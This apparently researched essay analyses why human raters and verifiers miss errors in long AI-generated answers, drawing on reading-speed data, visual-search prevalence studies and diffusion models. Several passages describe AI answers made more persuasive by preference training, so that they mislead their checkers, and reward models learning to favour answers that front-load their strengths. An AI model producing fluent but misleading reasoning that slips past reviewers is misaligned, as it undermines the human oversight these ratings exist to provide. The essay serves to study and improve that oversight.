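| Pace | Words per minute | Time for both answers | Covered in 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the usual range | 175 | 17.1 minutes | 6% |
| Average for non-fiction | 238 | 12.6 minutes | 8% |
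| Fast end of the usual range | 300 | 10 minutes | 10% |
| Duggan and Payne's skimmers | 600 | 5 minutes | 20% |

A rater with one minute to read two answers totaling 3,000 words would have to read more than 12 times faster than average to finish them. At the average pace, the rater would read about 119 words of each answer and have no time left to choose between them. By Carver's reasoning, a rater who understands 80% of what they read would then understand about 6% of the two answers.

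A rater who reads a few lines from several places may see enough to judge tone fairly, because condescension that runs throughout an answer is visible in almost any paragraph. The rater can probably also tell what each answer recommends. But if the wrong penalty is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, a rater reading for one minute at the average pace has about an 8% chance of reaching it. Many such raters could agree on which answer has the better tone when almost none of them had seen the mistake, so their overall preference would not be evidence of correctness.

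Duggan and Payne found no benefit from skimming for details and inferences, and checking a derivation depends on both. A skimmer could follow the plan of DeepSeek-R1's faulty proof and remember its conclusion without noticing that one inequality pointed the wrong way. Fast readers do still make some links between sentences, since Chen's participants remembered more from coherent texts than from scrambled ones even at 600 words a minute. But linking sentences is easier than checking that each step follows from the last.

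Sampling is especially weak when a verifier can spot an error only by comparing two distant lines. A verifier who reads at the average pace and has five minutes for 3,000 words can cover about 40% of the lines. If they pick those lines at random, the chance of reading both of the lines they need to compare is only about 16%.

The reading times in the table are also too short for a verifier, because Brysbaert left proofreading and similar tasks out of the average. In some old reading tests, students marked a word that spoiled the sense of each short paragraph. They read about 309 words a minute when the paragraphs were very easy, but only 130 to 154 on one test with harder paragraphs. At the slower speeds, two 1,500-word answers would take 20 to 23 minutes, and those students knew that every paragraph contained exactly one mistake.

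## Searching for an error that may not be there

Unlike the students in those old reading tests, a verifier usually doesn't know whether the text contains an error. Checking is often a search, like looking through a suitcase for a weapon. Finding one wrong step ends the search, but each sound passage is only weak evidence that the text has no errors.

### How much a clean passage reassures

Suppose an answer has n passages of equal length, and π is the chance that it contains one flaw, which could equally well be in any passage. A verifier who reads the flawed passage notices the flaw with probability q. If there is a flaw, the verifier will have caught it within the first k passages with probability kq/n. The chance that there is a flaw and the verifier has missed it so far is therefore π(1 − kq/n), and the chance of having found nothing, flaw or no flaw, is 1 − πkq/n. Dividing the first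 by the second gives the chance that a flaw remains after k clean passages:

π(1 − kq/n) / (1 − πkq/n).

The table uses a q of 0.7 and three values of π.

| Read without finding a flaw | π = 50% | π = 10% | π = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| Half the answer | 39% | 7% | 1.3% |
| All of it | 23% | 3% | 0.6% |
| All of it, twice | 8% | 1% | 0.2% |

The last row assumes that a second reading gives the verifier a fresh 70% chance of noticing the flaw, which may be too optimistic. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) reports that people looking for a letter T among Ls miss 5–10% of targets, and that missing one usually doesn't make them more likely to miss it again. But in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people missed some targets on both viewings almost twice as often as chance would predict. A verifier who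 doesn't know the conditions of a theorem will presumably overlook its misuse every time, so a second verifier with different knowledge may help more than a second reading by the same person.

During the first reading, the chance that the next passage will reveal a flaw rises even as the chance that one remains falls, because fewer places are left where the flaw could be. With ten passages and a π of 50%, the chance of discovery rises from 3.5% for the first passage to 5.1% for the tenth, then drops to 1.6% when the verifier starts again from the top. A verifier who had good reason to begin therefore has good reason to finish the first reading, unlike a reader who leaves a passage when learning slows.

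### Why rare errors make quitting look sensible

A verifier might check 600-word answers, each made up of ten passages that take 15 seconds apiece to read, stopping at the first flaw they find and otherwise reading to the end. If half the answers are flawed, the verifier spends about six minutes reading for every flaw found. That rises to 35 minutes if 10% are flawed, and to nearly three hours if 2% are.

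Reading also adds less to the verifier's accuracy when errors are rare. If half the answers are flawed, someone who approves everything unread is right 50% of the time, and someone who reads everything, catches 70% of the flaws and raises no false alarms is right 85% of the time. If 2% are flawed, the figures are 98% and 99.4%. A verifier who wants the highest reward rate, and loses little by missing an error, would read very little.

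Verifiers who judge the error rate by what they find will also underestimate it. If 10% of answers are flawed and a verifier reads half of each, the verifier will find flaws in only 3.5% of them, which makes reading on seem even less worthwhile. When nobody points out missed targets, people may also use how long their successful searches took to decide when to give up. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* (Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious, 2022) tested this by making targets appear near where people were looking at a chosen moment. The average time people took to find targets affected when they gave up on other displays, but the variability of those times did not. A verifier who keeps finding errors in opening paragraphs might similarly learn to stop too early.

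### The prevalence effect and hasty keypresses

Psychologists call the share of items that contain a target the target's prevalence. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in pictures somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that people often saw the rare target but had already pressed the key for "absent" out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among photographs of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of them could press another key to reverse their previous answer.

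| Share of targets missed | Present on 50% of trials | Present on 10% | Present on 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction key | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| With the key, before corrections | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| With the key, after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

When targets were rarest, people with the key corrected more than half of their misses, so many of those misses were slips of the hand. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that prevalence has no effect when people can correct themselves, but their data don't establish this. Misses still rose from 4% to 10%, and the group, ten people who each saw 20 targets in the rarest condition, was too small to rule out a real difference.

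The participants answered in under three seconds on average. Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, so habitual keypresses probably don't explain radiologists' misses. The same should be true of verifiers who read for several minutes. A button that reopens the last answer would still be a simple safeguard for verifiers who judge short answers.

### Two thresholds in one search

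Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, tested whether people miss rare targets only because they rush the most common answer. If so, people should also rush to say "present" when nearly every image contains a target. When 98% of the simulated baggage images contained a target, people made more false alarms and became much slower to say "absent", but they did not say "present" any faster. In a second experiment, the researchers raised and lowered prevalence gradually over 1,000 trials. People's bias towards one answer and the time they took to say "absent" followed these changes, while d′ and the time they took to say "present" stayed the same.

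Wolfe and Van Wert explain these results with two thresholds. One is the evidence a person needs before accepting an item as a target. The other is the quitting threshold, the point at which someone who has found nothing stops searching and answers "absent". When targets are rare, people demand more evidence for each item and give up sooner.

*Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) describes how such a search might work. People select a few items at a time, and evidence about each builds up as in the drift-diffusion model until they identify it as a target or dismiss it. If neither happens within a reasonable time, they drop that item and select another. A separate timer runs for the whole search, and they quit when it reaches its threshold.

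For a verifier, the items would be the claims in an answer or the steps of a proof. The verifier can miss a flaw by quitting before reaching it, by reading it and accepting it, or by giving up on a step that is hard to follow. In the formula, the quitting threshold determines k, while the other two kinds of miss lower q. If errors are so rare that a verifier reads 80% of each answer instead of all of it, and notices 60% of the flaws reached instead of 70%, the share of flaws caught falls from 70% to 48%.

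The largest review of these experiments supports the idea that people become more reluctant to report rare targets rather than less able to see them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people shifted strongly towards answering "absent", but their d′ did not change reliably. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

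A shift of this kind can be the best policy for maximizing correct verdicts. The earlier verifier with a d′ of 2, who rejects 84% of flawed answers and 16% of sound ones, follows the best policy if half the answers are flawed. When 10% are flawed, the best policy rejects 46% of the flawed answers and 2% of the sound ones. When 2% are flawed, it rejects only 17% of the flawed answers and almost none of the sound ones. The verifier's ability is the same in all three cases, but a project meant mainly to catch errors would need the verifier to reject many more answers in the third.

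Other researchers doubt that early quitting is the main cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes them to how much an item must stand out before people inspect it, at least in displays that change over time. A verifier whose mind wanders could scroll through every line and still miss the flaw.

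### Screeners and radiologists

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from the effect of prevalence. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast-screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one special session, where half the cases showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal work than in the special session. The special session may itself have made radiologists more careful, so prevalence might not account for the whole difference. An earlier laboratory study of radiologists, which Fleck and Mitroff cite, however, found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, professionals shifted their standard about as much as novices.

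People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it is rare. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* draws on millions of searches in a phone game called Airport Scanner. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searched for 78 kinds of forbidden item and spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A verifier who often sees wrong figures may likewise stay alert to them but miss a rarer error, such as an invented source, even if flawed answers are common overall.

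### One wrong sign in 722 manuscripts

People who check AI-generated mathematics can be looking for errors as rare as the cancers in breast screening. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

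Three in 722 is about four per 1,000. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. The true share of flawed manuscripts could be higher, since one day is a short time to find errors. If it were three in 722, a verifier who caught 70% of flaws would have to read about 340 manuscripts for each flawed one found.

The withdrawals also show a limit of the formula, which applies only if the flaw is somewhere in the text. If one of the two dependent papers took the faulty construction as given, someone checking it could have read every line and found nothing wrong. For such a paper, the n passages have to include the earlier work it relies on.

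All the prevalence experiments above used pictures, so they don't show how many more errors people miss in prose, proofs or computer code when errors are rare. Wolfe and colleagues do count overlooking typos in one's own papers as the same kind of failure as missing a T among Ls. A reviewer of AI-written code also has to decide when to stop looking, but running the code may expose a flaw that the reviewer missed. The quitting threshold should matter at least as much for text as for pictures, because a person can glance over a whole picture in seconds but needs minutes to read a long answer.

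### What planted errors would change

A project can plant errors in the text so that checkers encounter them more often. Airports do something similar with threat image projection, which adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested the idea with students who searched for rare letters. In every experiment, planted targets raised detection of the real ones, for example from 68% to 76% in the third. In three of the experiments, people took 5–8% longer to answer "absent", as they would with a higher quitting threshold.

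The third experiment, which tracked eye movements, showed no such slowing. People inspected 16.8 of the 24 letters before answering "absent" when there were planted targets, and 16.5 when there were none. But they changed where they looked first, favouring letters that resembled the target planted most often. In the second experiment, when every planted target was of one kind, people became no better at finding the other kind. Becker and colleagues accept that planted targets may raise the quitting threshold somewhat, but attribute most of the benefit to this change in where people look.

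If verifiers behave the same way, planting wrong early-repayment penalties in mortgage answers would teach them to check penalties. They might read a little longer but could still miss a false claim about tax. A project should therefore plant many kinds of error, in roughly the proportions it expects in real answers, and in both early and late passages. It may also need to plant them for a long time, because CREST's *detecting rare targets* reports that people's expectations about how often a target appears build up slowly.

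Feedback also needs to be designed carefully. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every item whether they were right increased the shift towards answering "absent", probably because most of the feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on planted targets. People improved even without feedback, but those who received it detected more targets overall.

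Planting errors may also increase false alarms. Suppose 2% of a project's answers have real flaws and the project plants errors in a tenth of all answers, so that verifiers see a flaw in about 12%. A verifier with a d′ of 2 who adopts the best policy for the new rate would catch about ten of the 20 real flaws in 1,000 answers, up from three or four, but would also wrongly reject about 22 sound answers, up from one or two. False alarms stayed very rare in the experiments by Becker and colleagues, where the letters were easy to identify once seen. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which bursts of frequent targets, the only one of seven remedies that helped, also raised false alarms.

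Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which a simpler intervention, showing people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, did not make them search more thoroughly. Highlighting unread paragraphs on a rating page might also fail. A second verifier may be a better use of money than planted errors, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

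To find out whether planted errors raise the quitting threshold or only redirect attention, a project could plant wrong figures for several weeks, then add a few errors of a kind its verifiers had not seen. It would also record how far they read in correct answers before approving them. If they read further and catch more of the new errors than a group that was not given the wrong figures, their quitting threshold has probably risen. If they catch more wrong figures but no more of the new errors, they have mainly learned to look for wrong figures.

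## Where long AI-generated text breaks the models' assumptions

The calculations about raters use equations that psychologists developed for much quicker decisions. *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence-Accumulation Modeling* (Boag, Innes and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions a task must meet for those equations to give meaningful results. Its 38 authors include several who built the models. The task of comparing two long answers fails most of these conditions.

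### The guide's conditions applied to a rater

The standard models assume that one uninterrupted build-up of evidence leads to one response. But a rater usually makes several decisions while working on a pair, such as whether to go back to the first answer and what to enter for each question on the form. The students who compared short stories gave six verdicts on every pair, so their median time of 5.2 minutes per pair covers all six. Boag and colleagues say that tasks that allow several responses to an item, or a change of mind, need other models.

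The drift-diffusion model also assumes that the evidence keeps the same average strength and direction throughout a decision. In the moving-dots task, the first frame already gives evidence about both possible answers. A rater who reads Answer A first knows nothing yet about Answer B and can only judge A against what a good answer usually looks like. The model tracks the difference in evidence between the two answers, which the rater doesn't have for the first few minutes.

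The models assume that people set their threshold before the item appears, since they can't match their caution to something they haven't seen. But a rater who reads for several minutes has time to change it. They may discover halfway through that the question is about a child's dose of medicine, and demand more evidence from then on. Thresholds may also fall the longer a decision takes.

The guide recommends about 200 trials for each condition, and these should differ only by random variation, but pairs of long answers differ in subject, length and difficulty. Raters may also tire or grow impatient over the many hours that 200 pairs would take.

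Boag and colleagues also suggest designing tasks hard enough that people get 5% to 35% of trials wrong, though the models don't assume this. Error rates for checking AI text can fall within this range, but a verifier with an error rate close to 5% would have to judge a great many proofs with known verdicts to make enough errors to analyse.

The last condition is that every response comes from weighing evidence. Pure guesses are easy to spot when the texts are long. Raters who daydream for a minute, or who ask a chatbot which answer is better and copy its verdict, are harder to spot because their response times can look normal.

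### Reading time inside the response time

In the models, a person takes in the material before deciding, but a rater does both at once while reading. Counting all the reading time as decision time would make a rater look more cautious when the answers were long.

A constant non-decision time cannot correct for reading time that varies from pair to pair, and this variation distorts estimates of ability as well as preference strength. Take the rater with a drift rate of 0.1 and a threshold of 10, whose decision times have a standard deviation of 58 seconds. Suppose this rater reads each pair in full at 240 words a minute before deciding, and the combined length of the pairs has a standard deviation of 240 words. Reading time then has a standard deviation of 60 seconds, which roughly doubles the variance of the response times. Because of this added variance, EZ-diffusion would count 33 seconds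 of reading time as decision time. It would also estimate a drift rate of 0.084 and a threshold of 12, so the rater would seem less able and more careful than they are.

If text lengths vary evenly around their average, adding the reading time also reduces the skew of this rater's response times to about a third of its original value. Boag and colleagues report that the standard models cannot fit response times that lack a long tail of slow responses.

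Subtracting a reading time based on each pair's word count can give a negative decision time. Two 600-word answers take 300 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so a rater who finds a serious mistake early and chooses after 100 seconds would have a decision time of minus 200 seconds.

The reading time to subtract from a rater's response time may also depend on how cautious the rater is. Lerche and Voss note that caution typically affects non-decision time even in laboratory tasks. Careful raters presumably read more slowly, so assuming a fixed reading speed would make them seem to spend longer deciding than they do.

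### An order the author chose

Every rater who reads an AI-generated answer from the top sees its sentences in the same order, so a misleading opening can affect all of them. In random-dot experiments, a computer draws new dots for every trial, so a misleading start affects only some trials.

Suppose ten points distinguish the two mortgage answers, six in favour of B and four in favour of A. A rater picks the first answer to lead by three points or, if neither does, the one ahead after all ten. If the points came in random order, the rater would choose A in 10 of the 210 possible orders, or about 5% of the time. But if three of A's points come first, every rater who follows this rule chooses A.

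Training could make the evidence in the opening paragraphs of an AI-generated answer a poorer guide to the rest of the answer. If raters often stop reading early, answers that put their strengths first will win more comparisons, and a reward model trained on those comparisons will score such answers higher.

### The case for applying the models to slower tasks

*Diffusion Modeling and Intelligence* (Lerche, von Krause and colleagues, 2020) disputes the rule that the diffusion model suits only decisions of up to about 1.5 seconds. It cites a 2019 validation study by Lerche and Voss, in which people saw rectangles with red or blue borders and took about seven seconds to judge which colour covered the larger total area. Lerche and Voss varied the difficulty, the instructions about speed and accuracy, the effort of responding and the rewards for each answer, and the model's parameters changed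 much as they do in faster tasks.

In the 2020 study, 125 people each did 18 tasks, with 100 trials per task. Nine tasks were quick, averaging about 0.7 seconds, and nine were slow, averaging 3.3 seconds. The slow tasks included finding the grammatical error in a sentence and deciding whether a set of scattered words could form a true statement. The researchers counted a fit as poor if it was worse than 99% of fits to data that the model had generated. By that standard, about 1.1% of fits were poor in both the quick and the slow tasks. The drift rates in the slow tasks also shared a factor that correlated strongly with general intelligence (0.68), which suggests that they measured a real ability.

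Lerche and colleagues accept that people do such tasks in steps. In the rectangle task, many participants compared one red and one blue rectangle at a time. Each comparison may have its own drift rate, but the researchers argue that the differences average out over many comparisons, leaving a roughly constant drift. They add that word recognition probably takes several stages too, and that the model has long worked for it.

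This answers well the objection that slow decisions are automatically unsuitable for the models. Boag and colleagues also accept that the models can work in some realistic tasks that take up to ten seconds. But the averaging argument needs the strong and weak steps to come in no particular order, as they did when a program generated the rectangles at random. The argument is weaker when an author has put the strong points first, or when one sentence near the end matters more than everything before it.

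The remaining gap in time is also large. The short-story comparison, at 5.2 minutes, takes about 45 times as long as a seven-second decision, which is itself less than five times as long as a 1.5-second one. An average reader reads about 28 words in seven seconds.

### When the rater has no settled preference

A drift rate describes evidence building towards the correct answer or the one the rater prefers, but sometimes neither exists. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. At other times, people form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

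Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores in two collections of human ratings. In one, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which the same person scored an identical exchange with an AI system at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as reflecting no real preference and 14 as reflecting preferences formed on the spot.

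Those shares cover only cases selected for being inconsistent, so they don't show how common either problem is. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of whether the content gave people any basis for a preference. Careless clicking would explain the greeting scores equally well, though the researchers reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks.

The other collection, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how often people rate inconsistently. People rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of 281 comparisons, and by more than 30 points in 17%. Scores on a long scale may vary more than choices between two answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one output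 is clearly better.

In the diffusion model, a rater with no preference has a drift rate of zero. With a threshold of 10, this rater chooses each answer half the time and takes 100 seconds on average. Suppose a second rater thinks about tone on half of all occasions, with a drift of 0.2 towards Answer A, and about accuracy on the other half, with a drift of 0.2 towards Answer B. This rater also chooses each answer half the time, but takes only 48 seconds on average. A researcher would infer a strong preference from the second rater's response times but no preference from their choices across occasions.

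Two of this rater's choices would match 96% of the time if the same consideration came to mind both times, but only half the time if the consideration were random on each occasion. A higher threshold would make each choice more likely to follow the consideration in mind at the time, but it would not make the rater more consistent from day to day. A model in which the drift rate varies randomly between occasions would fit the data, but its average drift of zero would hide the rater's two opposite opinions.

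A rater who has no opinion may not deliberate. Someone asked to score a greeting may just pick a number quickly, and a method that treats quick choices as strong preferences would then give that score a lot of weight.

### When the text persuades the reader of a mistake

AI systems can write convincing arguments for wrong answers. Such an argument, like the confident tone in the earlier mortgage example, can turn the drift towards the wrong response, so that people make more mistakes when they take more care.

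Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether an AI system's reasoning helps people judge its answers. Nineteen students checked AI answers to competition mathematics problems, and half of the answers were wrong. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly when they saw only the final answer and 80.9% when they also saw the written justification.

The study had fewer than 150 judgements of each kind, so the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 percentage points, and the justifications may have had no effect or a modest one in either direction. Sessions of 17 items took 27 minutes on average, or about 1.6 minutes per item including the students' confidence ratings. The researchers did not vary the time available, so it is unknown how the students would have done with five minutes per item. The result does show that giving people much more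 to read did not bring a large gain in accuracy.

The evidence that good writing hides mistakes comes from AI raters. Zhu and colleagues had other models judge a small language model, Tulu, on its answers to school arithmetic problems at different stages of its training. The AI raters accepted some wrong answers when they saw only the answer. After reading the justification, they rejected 72% of these at one stage of training, but only 60% after developers had trained Tulu further on preference comparisons. The researchers suggest that this further training made the reasoning behind wrong answers more fluent and so more convincing. People might react differently, since the AI raters agreed only moderately with the students.

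Taking more care usually makes raters more accurate, but it can make them less accurate if even a minority of texts are persuasive. Suppose the drift is 0.2 towards the better answer in 80% of pairs, but persuasive writing makes it 0.05 towards the worse answer in the other 20%.

| Threshold | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Accuracy on persuasive pairs | Accuracy overall | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
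| 5 | 88% | 38% | 78% | 20 s |
| 10 | 98% | 27% | 84% | 57 s |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 12% | 82% | 141 s |

Raising the threshold from 10 to 20 more than doubles the time and slightly lowers the accuracy. The extra reading barely improves accuracy on ordinary pairs, and on persuasive ones it makes the rater more likely to choose the worse answer. Paying this rater to be more careful would therefore produce slightly worse labels.

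The rater would do better with evidence from another source. Students who saw only a question and a final answer had almost nothing to read, so they must have got most of their evidence by working on the problem themselves.

### When the rater looks beyond the text

Zhu and colleagues banned scratch paper, calculators, search engines and chatbots. Such rules keep a task closer to the models' assumptions, but someone checking whether a mortgage penalty is correct should look it up.

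Suppose a rater reads two answers for 25 seconds, spends 60 seconds checking the penalty on the lender's website, and then chooses correctly 95% of the time. If the response times have a standard deviation of 20 seconds, EZ-diffusion gives a drift rate of 0.22, a threshold of 6.7 and a non-decision time of 57 seconds. The formulas therefore treat almost the whole check as non-decision time, even though the check settled the choice. The drift rate also implies that the rater can judge the text, which may not be true.

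Running code has a similar effect. A reviewer may wait two minutes for a test to finish, learning nothing until it gives a nearly decisive result. The response time then depends mostly on how long the test takes to run.

The model assumes that extra viewing time averages out noise by providing new evidence, as when an observer watches moving dots for another second. Rereading a sentence doesn't average out noise in this way because the words are the same each time, though it does help a reader whose attention lapsed or who now knows what to look for.

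The model's decision maker can only wait for more evidence or answer, but in all these cases the rater can also choose where the next piece of evidence comes from.

### Models that come closer to reading

Boag and colleagues list existing extensions of the standard models in which the evidence changes during a trial, a decision has several stages, or people's minds wander. Applying these to ratings would require much more detailed records than one response time per pair.

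One extension lets the drift depend on which answer the rater is reading. In a simple version, the drift towards A is k(V_A − θV_B) while the rater reads A, and k(θV_A − V_B) while the rater reads B. V_A and V_B are the values the rater places on the two answers, k sets the scale, and θ is the weight, between 0 and 1, given to the answer the rater is not reading. In the earlier scoring example, A was worth 6.45 and B 6.85. If θ were 0.3, the average drift would favour A whenever the rater spent more than 53% of the time on it. A longer answer could therefore gain an advantage just by taking longer to read. Fitting this model requires a record of which answer the rater is reading from moment to moment. Showing one answer at a time would provide this without an eye tracker, but would make the answers harder to compare.

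A staged model has separate drift rates and thresholds for each stage, such as a first reading and a later check. To fit one, a rating project would need to record when the rater first opens each answer, returns to one, visits another site or runs code. Zhu and colleagues' software logged each time a student switched browser tabs, to catch cheating. A rating project could use the same kind of log to time legitimate searches. The project could also ask raters for a provisional choice after the first reading and a final one after the check. This would divide one long response time into two shorter ones, although raters may be reluctant to change a choice they have already entered.

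The most detailed approach is to time each passage. The page would reveal one passage at a time and record how long the rater spends on it and whether they then choose, read on or go back. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the evidence for A in successive passages, with negative values favouring B. After k passages the rater's total is e₁ + … + e_k plus noise, and the rater chooses when this total reaches a threshold. All raters of a pair see the same passages, so if many choose A straight after the third, that passage probably contains strong evidence for A.

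Estimating the evidence in each passage would take many raters per pair, but large datasets usually have only one label per pair. Having half the raters read the answers in the opposite order would help separate the effect of a passage's content from the effect of its position. Because raters could not skim ahead, the results would describe people who read in the order the page allows.

Voss and colleagues advise checking that a new kind of task meets the model's assumptions before using the model to interpret it. For long answers, a project could check this in two ways. Paying raters more for accuracy should raise the estimated threshold, and adding the same neutral sentences to both answers should lengthen only the estimated reading time. If the added sentences also change the estimated threshold or drift rate, the estimates still can't distinguish a cautious or less able rater from one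 who had more to read.
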